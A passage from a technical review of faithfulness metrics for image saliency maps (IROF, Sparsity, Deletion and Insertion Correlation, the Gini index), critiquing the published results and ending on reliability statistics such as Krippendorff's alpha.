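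The paper's reporting of these tests is careless. According to the caption and the text, all the p-values for gradient saliency are below 0.05, but two of the five are above it, including the one for IROF with black. In the appendix, the results for SmoothGrad and gradient saliency are identical to the last digit for all five metrics, so one set is almost certainly a copy of the other. Neither error affects the paper's clearest result, which is for Grad-CAM with segments filled with the mean colour.

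The tests have two larger limitations. First, they measure only the drop after 10% of the segments are removed, while an IROF score is the area over the whole curve. Second, they measure sensitivity rather than validity. A low p-value shows that removing the marked segments affects the network differently from removing random ones, but not that the map reflects what the network relied on. Rieger and Hansen describe their null hypothesis as the explanation containing no information, but their own ImageNet results show that an edge detector, which doesn't use the network, can also easily beat random removal.

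### Scores on ImageNet

Rieger and Hansen scored the methods on 100 correctly classified photographs with each of five networks, using random removal and Sobel edge detection as baselines. The scores in the table appear to be percentages of the largest possible area. The IROF paper's table omits Guided Backpropagation, but *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019) reports the same scores with that method included. The columns are ordered from the least to the most accurate network on ImageNet. The last row is calculated by subtraction and appears in neither paper.

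| Method | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Inception | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.4 | 65.5 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 50.1 |
| Sobel | 79.6 | 75.6 | 74.5 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| LIME | 73.4 | 66.7 | 67.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Gradient saliency | 81.4 | 76.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 72.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 79.8 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 84.3 | 80.9 | 77.6 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
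| SmoothGrad | 83.9 | 77.5 | 77.7 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.1 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 73.5 |
| *Grad-CAM minus random* | 17.7 | 13.0 | 16.8 | 18.4 | 23.4 |

Every method beats random removal on every network, and all except LIME also beat Sobel on all five networks. Rieger and Hansen take this as evidence that the methods based on backpropagation capture something about the classification. The margins over Sobel are small, though. Integrated Gradients is ahead by 0.2 on VGG19 and by 0.6 on ResNet-50. Even compared with Grad-CAM, Sobel achieves between three fifths and four fifths of the gain over random removal, depending on the network. Finding the object's edges could therefore account for most of these methods' gain in IROF.

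It is also hard to tell how many of the differences are real. The paper gives all standard errors as below 0.05, which must be on a scale from 0 to 1, because an error of 0.05 percentage points over 100 images would mean that the scores hardly varied from image to image. The errors could therefore be as large as five points on the table's scale, while Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad differ by 0.1 points on ResNet-101. A paired comparison might still separate the methods, since they share the same images, but Rieger and Hansen don't report one.

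The 2019 paper concludes that the ranking of the methods varies considerably between networks, but the 2020 paper concludes from the same scores that it is relatively constant, with LIME and Guided Backpropagation as exceptions. Guided Backpropagation ranks first on ResNet-50 and last on Inception, so the ranking is constant only without these two methods. Among the remaining four, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad take the top two places on every network.

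### Are less accurate networks easier to explain?

The IROF paper's most ambitious claim is that networks face a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which Rieger and Hansen infer from the generally higher scores on less accurate networks. They suggest that engineers in medicine and other high-stakes fields could use IROF to measure a network's interpretability and weigh it against accuracy.

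The random baseline undermines this claim. Removing random segments scores 68.4 on VGG19 but only 50.1 on Xception, and the random scores fall steadily from the least accurate network to the most accurate. Random removal doesn't use any explanation of the network, so this trend must reflect how quickly each network fails when patches of its input disappear. Rieger and Hansen included the baselines to check for this vulnerability, but they didn't subtract them when they compared the networks.

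Grad-CAM's gain over the random score is 17.7 points on VGG19 and 23.4 on Xception, so subtracting the random score reverses the trend between those two networks. This does not prove the opposite claim, since a low random score also leaves more room for improvement. As a share of the distance between the random score and 100, the gain is 56% on VGG19, 47% on Xception and 38% on ResNet-50, which follows no clear order. Five networks are also too few to establish such a relationship. The safest reading is that IROF scores can be used to compare methods on the same network, but not to compare networks.

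### Skin lesions

Rieger and Hansen's second experiment used photographs of skin lesions from the 2018 ISIC challenge. They retrained the last layer of an Xception network, originally trained on ImageNet, to distinguish seven conditions, and the network reached 66.4% accuracy.

| Random | LIME | Gradient saliency | Integrated Gradients | Sobel | Guided Backpropagation | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
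| 19.2 | 23.2 | 25.7 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 33.0 | 35.2 | 35.3 |

Sobel edge detection scores 30.3, beating Integrated Gradients at 29.2 and gradient saliency at 25.7. Rieger and Hansen call this interesting because medical researchers often use gradient saliency to check their networks. If IROF is right, a doctor would learn more about which regions affected this network's output from an edge map than from a gradient map. But the metric may favour edges here for some other reason, and we can't tell which explanation is correct from this experiment. Rieger and Hansen ask for more experiments because they retrained the network only lightly and on a small dataset.

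They also describe the ranking as identical to the one on ImageNet, which is too strong for Xception, the one network that appears in both experiments. For Xception, LIME ranked third of the six methods on ImageNet and Grad-CAM fourth, but on skin lesions Grad-CAM ranked second and LIME last.

Rieger and Hansen conclude from the lower scores overall that diagnoses of skin lesions are harder to interpret than classifications of natural images. But random removal also scores much lower on skin lesions, at 19.2 against 50.1 on natural images, probably partly because there are fewer classes. A network with 1,000 classes can give almost no probability to the original class once the image is blank. With seven classes, the probabilities on a blank image average one in seven, so the curve often has less room to fall.

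### Averaging several maps

Rieger and Hansen first used IROF, before publishing a separate description of it, to test whether combining saliency methods improves them. Their 2019 paper makes the argument by supposing that a true map $\hat{E}$ exists. If $J$ methods give the maps $E_1, \dots, E_J$ for an image and $\bar{E}$ is their average, then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\lVert E_j-\hat{E}\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{E}-\hat{E}\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\lVert E_j-\bar{E}\rVert^2$$

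The left side is the typical squared error of a single method. The last term measures how much the methods disagree, and it can't be negative, so the error of the average is never larger than the typical error.

Despite this guarantee, the average map can be less accurate than one of the maps it combines. Suppose the true saliency of a pixel is 0.6 and two methods give 0.2 and 0.6. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0, with a mean of 0.08. The average map gives 0.4, with a squared error of 0.04, which is half that mean, but the second method alone was exactly right. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the methods share, such as a tendency to mark edges. And the argument assumes that all the maps estimate the same quantity, but the gradient and Integrated Gradients, for example, estimate different ones.

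Rieger and Hansen tested two versions, both built from the five gradient-based methods in the table. AGG-Mean scales each map so that its values sum to one, then averages the maps. AGG-Var also divides each pixel's average by the standard deviation across the methods plus a constant, so pixels on which the methods disagree count for less. On ResNet-101, AGG-Mean scored 81.1, compared with 77.8 for the best individual method. It also had the highest score on three of the other networks, but it tied with Guided Backpropagation at 80.9 on ResNet-50, contrary to the paper's claim that it beat every individual method on every network. AGG-Var was never more than 0.5 points better than AGG-Mean, which is unsurprising because the constant was ten times the average standard deviation, so disagreement between the methods had little effect.

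*Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022) provides an independent test. It combines seven methods, four of which Rieger and Hansen had not used, and scores the results by insertion and deletion on 2,000 images from each of two datasets. On ImageNet, the plain average had a better insertion score than any single method. Its deletion score was close to the best, but three methods beat it. AGG-Var, which takes disagreement between methods into account, scored slightly better than the plain average on ImageNet insertion (0.3819 against 0.3808) and the same on traffic signs. The benefit of averaging therefore does not depend on IROF, and AGG-Var's advantage over a plain average looks negligible.

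### Software versions

Many researchers who report IROF scores use a software package, and these packages allow settings that differ from the paper's. By default, Quantus segments images with SLIC and fills the removed segments with a mean value, but it also offers Felzenszwalb segmentation and black, white or random fills. It divides each saliency map by its maximum, which doesn't change the ranking of the segments if the maximum is positive.

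The treatment of negative saliency affects the ranking of segments. Rieger and Hansen kept only positive values on ImageNet and report that this made a negligible difference. Quantus keeps the signs by default, but users can take absolute values instead. If half the pixels in a segment have a saliency of 0.6 and the other half −0.6, the segment's average is 0.3 under the paper's rule, 0 under Quantus's default and 0.6 with absolute values. Such a segment could move from the middle of the ranking to either end.

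In attribench, another package, the user can remove the most or least relevant segments first and can stop before the image is empty. By default, the package uses 100 steps and records the "linear" output, which presumably means logits rather than probabilities. Logits can be negative, so the area is no longer limited to the range 0 to 1.

Published formulas are also not a reliable guide to what a paper computed. *Relational Local Explanations* (Borisov and Kasneci, 2022) prints a fraction with the original score in both the numerator and the denominator, which always equals 1. The formula in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) gives the average height of the curve, so a lower value would be better, but the text beneath it says that higher is better. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation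 Test* (2024) describes a function that perturbs the segment at one given rank, which could mean that each segment is restored before the next one is removed. These are probably errors in the writing, not the code, but a reader who followed the formulas literally would get different scores.

### IROF in later studies

Borisov and Kasneci used IROF to compare their own method, RLE, with others on 50 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50. RLE scored 0.434, LIME 0.421, SHAP 0.368, Integrated Gradients 0.211 and random attribution 0.179. The scores vary by about 0.2 from image to image, so RLE's lead of 0.013 over LIME means very little. LIME's lead over Integrated Gradients is more informative because it reverses Rieger and Hansen's result on ResNet-50, where Integrated Gradients was almost ten points ahead of LIME and LIME barely beat random removal. Both studies used SLIC segments and ImageNet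 photographs, so some difference in the settings must have reversed the order. LIME's own settings are one candidate, since its maps depend on how many regions and random samples the user chooses.

Klotz and colleagues applied IROF to satellite and aerial images using Quantus. All five methods they tested beat random attribution on all three datasets, but their ranking changed between datasets. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records the fall in the model's score, came first on one dataset with an IROF score of 0.68. On another it came last of the five with 0.48, where random attribution scored 0.44.

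According to the study, IROF can mislead on aerial images because farmland can cover nearly the whole frame, unlike a bird in a photograph, and any remaining field is enough for the network to recognise it. In one example, the network still gave farmland a score of 0.98 with the most relevant 10% of the pixels removed, and 0.64 with half removed. A faithful saliency map therefore gets a poor IROF score for farmland but a good one for a small building in the same image.

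Klotz and colleagues also tested IROF with MetaQuantus, a method from Hedström and colleagues that disturbs the image or the network and checks whether a metric's scores stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. IROF scored 0.60 out of 1, in the middle of the ten metrics tested. In a follow-up on one dataset, removing the least relevant segments first instead of last raised its score from 0.64 to 0.75. This fits their explanation, because this order leaves the important regions of a small class in place until late in the process.

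Wood and colleagues examined a network that identifies mineral grains from two microscope images of each grain, taken under different polarised light. They removed segments from one image at a time and compared five saliency methods with random order on 30 grains. The differences in AOC ranged from −0.043 to 0.057, and none was distinguishable from zero after correction for the number of comparisons. Grad-CAM did better than random order on average for one of the two kinds of image, but worse on 10 of the 30 grains.

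Wood and colleagues stress that this does not show the maps are worthless. With the second image intact, removing segments from the first often lowered the score only a little, which left less room for a good ranking to stand out. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a small sample is enough in general. Rieger and Hansen needed only 40 photographs to separate gradient saliency from random removal, but that was for one kind of image and one fill colour.

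### The choice of segments

Every IROF score depends on a segmentation computed independently of the network. Rieger and Hansen chose 300 segments ad hoc. In preliminary experiments they saw similar results with a second algorithm, Quickshift, and they hypothesise that the choice hardly matters. They give no figures and say a fuller study would be needed. Wood and colleagues set SLIC to produce 60 segments, a fifth as many. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists the size of the removed regions among the choices that affect removal metrics in general.

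IROF also misses errors within a segment. Shuffling the saliency values inside each segment would leave every segment's average unchanged, and so the IROF score too. A map that marks the junco's eye and a map that marks the feathers around it get the same score if SLIC puts both in one segment. With 300 segments in a 224 by 224 pixel image, the average segment covers about 167 pixels, a patch roughly 13 pixels wide. IROF can't judge detail finer than that, which is a reason to be careful when using it to choose between sharp maps.

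Another limitation is that segments deal with redundancy only between neighbouring pixels, not across an image. The two wheels of the car in the earlier example would lie in different segments, so the network could still recognise the car from one wheel after the other was removed.

Finally, the method assumes that the data has meaningful segments. Photographs do, since objects and their parts usually differ in colour from their surroundings. Rieger and Hansen see no natural way to divide a text or an EEG recording of brain activity into independent segments, and they leave this to future research. The Quantus implementation accepts only images.

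## Gomez et al.: scoring the saliency values as well as their order

IROF changes what the evaluator removes, but like deletion and insertion it uses a saliency map only to decide the order of removal. Gomez and colleagues object that this ignores much of what a viewer sees. Suppose one map gives a junco's head the value 1 and its wing 0.9, and a second map gives them 1 and 0.1. A viewer would conclude that the wing mattered about as much as the head from the first map, but hardly at all from the second. Yet if both maps rank the remaining patches in the same order, they have the same DAUC and IAUC.

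Gomez and colleagues therefore consider these areas insufficient on their own. They propose also reporting three metrics that use the saliency values: Sparsity, Deletion Correlation (DC) and Insertion Correlation (IC).

### Different maps with the same DAUC and IAUC

Their demonstration starts from a Score-CAM map for a ResNet-50 network and a photograph from CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. They multiplied every value in the map by a constant $a$ and applied the softmax function across the map:

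$$S'_i = \frac{e^{aS_i}}{\sum_j e^{aS_j}}$$

A larger $a$ concentrates the map on its highest values. Since $e^{aS}$ increases with $S$, the order of the cells doesn't change. Gomez and colleagues show four maps that look clearly different but have identical DAUC and IAUC.

The same thing happens in the four-patch junco example, where blacking out the head, wing, branch and sky in turn lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the map's values are 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. With $a=1$ they become 0.39, 0.26, 0.20 and 0.15. With $a=10$ the head gets 0.98, the wing 0.02 and the other two almost nothing. The DAUC is 0.417 for all three sets of values because the order of the patches doesn't change.

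In this demonstration, the network and its scores stay the same while the map changes. At most one version of the map can therefore show the sizes of the effects correctly, and DAUC doesn't help identify it. This matters to anyone who reads a heatmap's brightness as a quantity, though not to someone who only wants to know which region ranked first.

### Sparsity

Sparsity measures how narrowly a map is focused. Saliency methods produce values on very different scales, so the calculation begins by rescaling the map to the range from 0 to 1 (min-max rescaling), and then divides the maximum by the mean:

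$$S' = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}, \qquad \text{Sparsity} = \frac{S'_{\max}}{S'_{\text{mean}}} = \frac{1}{S'_{\text{mean}}}$$

The last step works because the maximum is always 1 after rescaling. In the junco example, the values 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 have a mean of 0.475, so the Sparsity is 2.11. The values 1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 have the same order and DAUC, but a mean of 0.2875 and a Sparsity of 3.48.

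Gomez and colleagues suggest that a map with a high value could be easier to understand because it highlights only a few elements of the image. They leave testing this to user studies.

The Sparsity formula uses neither the network nor the class score. A map whose only bright cell is in an empty corner of the sky therefore gets the highest possible Sparsity, which is 49 for a 7 by 7 grid. Gomez et al. acknowledge this and say that Sparsity is meant to complement metrics that do use the class score. Sparsity is undefined for a completely uniform map, because the map's maximum equals its minimum and the rescaling divides by zero.

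Another weakness is that the rescaling depends entirely on the highest and lowest cells. A map of 49 cells in which nine have the value 1 and the other 40 have 0.1 has a Sparsity of 5.4. If just one of the nine bright cells rises to 2, the Sparsity jumps to 10.2. If one of the dim cells falls to −1 instead, the Sparsity drops to 1.6, because the rescaling lifts the other dim cells to 0.55. Grad-CAM avoids this last problem because it keeps only positive values, but methods that give signed values, such as Integrated Gradients, do not.

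### Calibration and the two correlations

The other two metrics concern a property that Gomez and colleagues call calibration. They borrow the word from research on prediction scores, where a network is calibrated if, for example, its predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They call a saliency map perfectly calibrated if, for any two cells with saliencies $S$ and $S'$ and effects $v$ and $v'$ on the class score,

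$$\frac{S}{S'} = \frac{v}{v'}$$

If one cell has twice the saliency of another, removing it should lower the class score twice as much. DC estimates how close a map comes to this, using the same removals as DAUC. It is the Pearson correlation between the saliency of the cell removed at each step and the resulting fall in the class score.

IC does the same while restoring the cells of a blurred image, as in IAUC. If $s_k$ is the saliency of the $k$-th cell in the ranking, $c_0$ the score at the start and $c_k$ the score after $k$ steps, then

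$$\mathrm{DC} = \rho(s, v), \quad v_k = c_{k-1} - c_k \qquad\qquad \mathrm{IC} = \rho(s, v), \quad v_k = c_k - c_{k-1}$$

The subtraction is reversed because removing an important cell should lower the score and restoring one should raise it. An effect in the expected direction is therefore positive in both cases, and a higher correlation is better. An evaluator who has already computed DAUC and IAUC can compute DC and IC without running the network again.

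The paper instead pairs $s_k$ with $c_k - c_{k+1}$, where $c_k$ is the score after $k$ removals. That difference is the drop caused by removing the next cell, so this is probably a slip in the notation. Code that followed it literally would leave out the first drop, often the largest, and change the DC of the junco map with values 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 from 0.94 to 0.90.

### Correlation is weaker than proportionality

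The four removals in the junco example lower the score by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The table compares four maps that all give this removal order, if the evaluator removes the branch before the sky when they tie.

| Map | Head, wing, branch, sky | DAUC | Sparsity | DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 0.417 | 2.11 | 0.94 |
| Peaked | 1, 0.1, 0.05, 0 | 0.417 | 3.48 | 0.96 |
| Proportional | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.417 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
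| Nearly flat | 1, 0.95, 0.925, 0.925 | 0.417 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Only the proportional map meets the definition of calibration. The nearly flat map also gets a DC of 1, although it shows the head as only 8% more important than the branch and the head's effect was four times as large. Adding a constant to every saliency value keeps the points on a rising straight line, so the correlation stays at 1, but calibration also requires the line to pass through zero.

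DC also ranks the peaked map slightly above the graded one, although the graded map fits the definition much better on this comparison. The drop for the head is twice the drop for the wing. The graded map makes the head 1.7 times as important as the wing, while the peaked map makes it ten times as important. A metric that measured the distance from the best-fitting line through zero would be closer to what Gomez and colleagues say they want.

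Sparsity can't separate the proportional map from the nearly flat one either, because min-max rescaling turns both into 1, 0.33, 0 and 0. Software that stretches a heatmap's colours over the full range would also make the two look the same, so a viewer would need the original numbers to tell them apart.

### The benchmark on bird photographs

Gomez and colleagues computed all five metrics on CUB-200-2011. Six of the maps explain the same ResNet-50 network. One of these, AM, is the average of the last layer's feature maps and does not depend on the class the evaluator wants to explain. The other five maps come from attention models, networks that compute a saliency map as part of making their prediction. The table orders each group by DAUC, from best to worst.

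| Map | DAUC (lower is better) | IAUC | Sparsity | DC | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ResNet-50:* | | | | | |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0161 | 0.21 | 6.73 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| Score-CAM | 0.0207 | 0.27 | 5.96 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.0215 | 0.26 | 8.54 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| RISE | 0.0279 | 0.18 | 6.63 | 0.57 | −0.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0286 | 0.16 | 5.28 | 0.35 | −0.12 |
| AM | 0.0362 | 0.22 | 4.04 | 0.31 | −0.09 |
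| *Attention models:* | | | | | |
| BR-NPA | 0.0155 | 0.49 | 16.02 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| B-CNN | 0.0208 | 0.30 | 12.74 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| IBP | 0.0811 | 0.48 | 6.56 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| ProtoTree | 0.2122 | 0.43 | 13.75 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.2964 | 0.37 | 2.18 | 0.10 | −0.06 |

Among the maps for ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ has the best DAUC, Score-CAM the best IAUC, RISE the best DC, and Ablation-CAM the best IC and Sparsity. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Ablation-CAM leads Score-CAM by 0.01 on IC, and the published results don't include error estimates.

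RISE's lead on DC is much larger, at 0.57 against 0.36 for Ablation-CAM, even though RISE ranks only fourth of the six methods on DAUC. RISE weights its random masks by the class score, so its values may follow the size of the score changes more closely than gradient-based values do. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ have the same DC, and AM is barely behind Score-CAM. AM ignores the class, but for photographs that mostly show one bird, it gets almost the same DC as several methods designed to explain the class.

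BR-NPA has the best DAUC, IAUC and Sparsity of all eleven maps. The same three researchers developed it with a fourth, so an independent comparison would be welcome. The size of its maps may also improve its scores. In a later study by the same group, BR-NPA's maps had 56 by 56 cells and those of an ordinary ResNet-50 had 14 by 14. A finer grid raises the highest possible Sparsity and makes each removed piece smaller. If the maps here had sizes similar to those in the later study, the scores of the two kinds of model are not fully comparable.

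The attention models also produce several maps per image, but each of the five metrics takes only one. Gomez and colleagues scored the first map, which these models treat as the most important, and acknowledge that this leaves out part of the model's behaviour. Averaging the maps would wrongly give them equal weight, and the correct weights may be hard to estimate for so many different designs. ProtoPNet's poor DAUC could therefore mean that its first map is wrong, or that its other maps show evidence that the evaluator removed too late. ProtoPNet is also a different network from ResNet-50, so its confidence may fall more slowly whichever cells are removed.

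### Why is IC close to zero?

Ten of the eleven IC values are negative, and all are within 0.12 of zero. Gomez and colleagues take this to mean that the saliency values reflect the effects on the class score no better than random values would. Their explanation is that these methods were not designed to be calibrated. They explicitly do not conclude that the methods perform badly, and they present calibration as a property that might be useful.

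The way IC is computed suggests another explanation. The evaluator restores the cells in order of decreasing saliency, so the saliencies always run from high to low. The correlation can be clearly positive only if the increases in the score also tend to shrink from step to step. If they grow instead, IC is negative for every map whose values are not all equal.

The first increases will probably be small, because a single sharp patch in a blurred photograph may not be enough for a network to tell one bird species from 199 others, and because the softmax keeps a class's probability low until its logit exceeds the other classes' logits. Suppose the score in the junco example starts at 0.05 on the blurred image and rises to 0.1, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.9 as the evaluator restores the head, wing, branch and sky. The increases are 0.05, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.05. The graded map then has an IC of −0.04, compared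 with a DC of 0.94 on the same network.

The areas under the benchmark's curves support this explanation. If an insertion curve starts near 0 and ends at its highest point, which counts as 1, then 1 minus the area under it is the average fraction of the image restored when the score rose. The six ResNet-50 maps have IAUC values between 0.16 and 0.27, so the gains came, on average, after roughly 73% to 84% of the image was sharp again. By then the evaluator was restoring cells that the maps rank low. A similar calculation shows that the deletion losses came, on average, after only 1.6% to 3.6% of the image had turned black.

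Removing the most salient cells from a complete image therefore had a huge effect on the network's output, but restoring the same cells to a blurred image had very little. A low IC could mean that the map's values are wrong or that the network needs most of the picture to recognise the bird, and the benchmark can't distinguish these explanations. IC also seems to add little to IAUC for these six maps, since the two metrics rank them almost identically.

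### Each drop depends on the earlier removals

Calibration is defined as if each cell had one fixed effect on the class score. In the junco example, removing the wing lowers the score by 0.1 if the rest of the image is intact, but by 0.2 if the head has already been removed. A map cannot be calibrated to both of these effects.

DC measures the drop in score when each cell is removed after the cells ranked above it, so maps with different rankings are compared with different sets of effects. If a map ranks the wing above the head, the wing's effect is 0.1 and the head's is 0.5. If it ranks the head first, these effects are 0.2 and 0.4. Once the score is close to zero, DC also can't properly measure the importance of the remaining cells, because removing them can't lower the score much further, even if they would have been important in the full image.

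Redundancy causes a related problem. In the earlier example, the network recognises the car from either wheel, and a sensible map gives both wheels the value 1 and the tree and road 0. Removing the first wheel has no effect, and removing the second lowers the score by 0.8. The DC is 0.58, and no map of this image can do better, because the wheel removed first must have at least as high a saliency as the one removed second. The highest possible DC therefore differs between images, which makes an average of 0.35 hard to interpret. It could come from poorly calibrated maps or from images on which even the best map would score well below 1.

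### The non-cumulative variants

*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) introduces versions of DC and IC in which each step does not depend on earlier ones. DC-NC restores each blacked-out cell before removing the next. IC-NC starts from the fully blurred image each time and reveals a single cell. Both then correlate the changes with the saliencies, as before.

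DAUC and IAUC can't have such variants. If each cell is removed on its own, the set of scores is the same in any order, and Gomez and Mouchère point out that the area then no longer depends on the map. The correlations still depend on the map because they pair each score change with the saliency of its cell.

With the earlier single-removal drops for the junco (0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02), the graded map has a DC-NC of 0.91 and the peaked map 0.99. DC-NC compares every map with the same four effects, but redundancy distorts it more than DC. In the car example, the sensible map's score falls from a DC of 0.58 to a DC-NC of −0.58, because neither wheel matters while the other is visible. IC-NC would handle the car better, since revealing either wheel alone could be enough for the network, but it would miss the importance of parts that only work together.

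The non-cumulative version measures how much a cell matters when everything else is present, and the cumulative version measures how much it matters once the higher-ranked cells are gone, so neither is right in general. Reporting both would at least show how far the conclusion depends on that choice. The non-cumulative versions can't reuse the scores from DAUC and IAUC, so they need their own runs of the network, 49 more for a grid of 7 by 7 cells.

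Gomez and Mouchère used these variants to study how training affects the metrics, across 12 saliency methods and five datasets. On Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs, IC-NC reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 for a normally trained network. This statistic measures how consistent the ranking of the methods is across images, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance level.

### How new are the metrics?

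Gomez et al. overstate the novelty of their work when they describe sparsity and calibration as previously unstudied properties of saliency maps, and when they say they believe DC and IC are the first objective metrics of calibration.

The 2018 faithfulness metric of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola already correlates relevance values with drops in the predicted probability, and Tomsett and colleagues had applied it to saliency maps of photographs before Gomez and colleagues published their metrics in 2022. Their paper cites neither work. Compared with the 2018 metric, it adds cumulative removal, the use of whole map cells instead of single pixels, a version based on insertion, and an explicit definition of calibration. DC-NC drops the cumulative removal, so it is essentially the 2018 metric with larger patches.

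Researchers had also measured sparsity. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, used the Gini index, which economists know as a measure of inequality. They applied it to the absolute values of an explanation. If $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(d)}$ are these values in rising order, the index is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\sum_j v_{(j)}}\left(\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}\right)$$

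The Gini index is 0 if all the values are equal and approaches 1 if a single value makes up the entire total. The four junco maps in the earlier table have Gini indices of 0.43 (graded), 0.66 (peaked), 0.31 (proportional) and 0.02 (nearly flat). Unlike Sparsity, the Gini index distinguishes the proportional map from the nearly flat one.

The Gini index also depends much less on single cells than Sparsity does. In the earlier example with nine bright cells out of 49, the Gini index is 0.51 and Sparsity is 5.4. Doubling one bright cell raises the Gini index to 0.54 and Sparsity to 10.2. Changing one dim cell to −1 instead raises the Gini index to 0.52 and lowers Sparsity to 1.6. The Gini index is also defined for a uniform map. It looks like the better measure for most purposes, though Sparsity is easier to explain.

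Chalasani and colleagues had a different purpose from Gomez and colleagues. They compared networks to find out whether adversarial training leads to more concise explanations. This training uses images slightly altered to mislead the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, adversarial training raised the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57%. A standard penalty on large weights raised the index by only 0.022 and lowered accuracy more. On handwritten digits, the index rose by 0.06 with adversarial training and by 0.004 with the weight penalty.

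The saliency method stayed the same in these results while the network changed, so a sparsity score depends on the network as well as the method. A map can be diffuse because the network relies on many weak features. A faithful map of such a network should be diffuse, and a method that always produced one neat spot would fail to show those features. Chalasani and colleagues also note that explanations for handwritten digits are already sparse for an ordinary network, since most of each image is black. They therefore report improvements over that network instead of comparing raw scores between datasets.

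Later studies still use the Gini index. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) uses it to measure how easily people can pick out the important features. Karjauv and Albayrak report a sparseness score from the Quantus toolkit, citing Chalasani and colleagues for the metric. On ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM scored 42.7 and their own method, LaFAM, scored 34.8. LaFAM averages a layer's activation maps, much as AM does, and AM also had a lower Sparsity than Grad-CAM on the bird photographs. Karjauv and Albayrak argue that LaFAM's lower score is not necessarily a fault, because a map that covers every object in a crowded scene will be less sparse than one that covers only the predicted object.

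### A second test on embryo images

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) applied DC and IC to a medical task in *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification*. They trained networks to recognise 16 stages of development in microscope images of human embryos, then scored nine kinds of saliency map on 100 random test images.

Every DC was positive on birds, but six of the nine were negative on embryos. RISE had the highest DC of the eleven maps on birds, at 0.57, and the lowest of the nine on embryos, at −0.22. Ablation-CAM's DC stayed positive, at 0.27. DC and IC also had opposite signs for every kind of map except RISE's, and Gomez and colleagues report that the two metrics tend to rank the maps in reverse order. If both metrics measured the same property of a map, their scores should at least have the same sign.

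Some of the negative values are hard to reconcile with the deletion curves. RISE's DAUC on embryos was 0.113, which suggests that the score was low for most of the removal and that the main losses came early. The most salient cells are removed first, so early losses would normally produce a positive correlation. Averages over 100 images could hide very different curves, including some where the score rises at first, but Gomez et al. do not examine this.

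In that paper, Gomez et al. write that masking is an unreliable way to measure an area's effect because the change in the score depends on which other areas are masked. They add that researchers need to understand this dependence before they can agree on how to measure the effect. The problem applies directly to DC and IC, which they had proposed earlier the same year. Until someone resolves it, a high DC is best read as describing one network, one dataset and one order of removal.

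## Whether scores agree across images and across metrics

DC and IC gave conflicting results on the embryo images. Nobody can say which was right without a true saliency map, but researchers can detect this kind of disagreement without one, and have used it to test the metrics themselves.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it claims to measure. A metric that ranked saliency methods alphabetically would be perfectly reliable, because it would give the same ranking for every image, but it would have no validity as a measure of faithfulness. An evaluator can test reliability just by comparing the metric's scores with each other, but would need the true maps to test validity directly.

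Tomsett and colleagues argue that this is still informative because a metric must be reliable to be valid, so low reliability counts against it even though high reliability doesn't prove it valid. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses the same reasoning. In their analogy with psychological testing, the network is the person taking the tests, each saliency method is a test, the metric is the marking scheme, and each image is a rater who gives the network all the tests. This leads to three checks.

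| Kind of reliability | Question about a saliency metric | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | Does the metric rank the methods in the same order on every image? | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Inter-method | Do the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image? | Spearman correlation |
| Internal consistency | Do different metrics agree about the maps of one method? | Spearman correlation |

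The Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Tomsett and colleagues call the analogy imperfect, and one difference affects how to read their results. Human raters usually judge the same piece of work, but each image produces its own maps. If Grad-CAM is more faithful on a photograph of a large dog and Integrated Gradients is more faithful on one of a thin-legged wading bird, a valid metric would rank the two methods differently on the two photographs. Inconsistent rankings can therefore come from a poor metric or from real differences between the maps.

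### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

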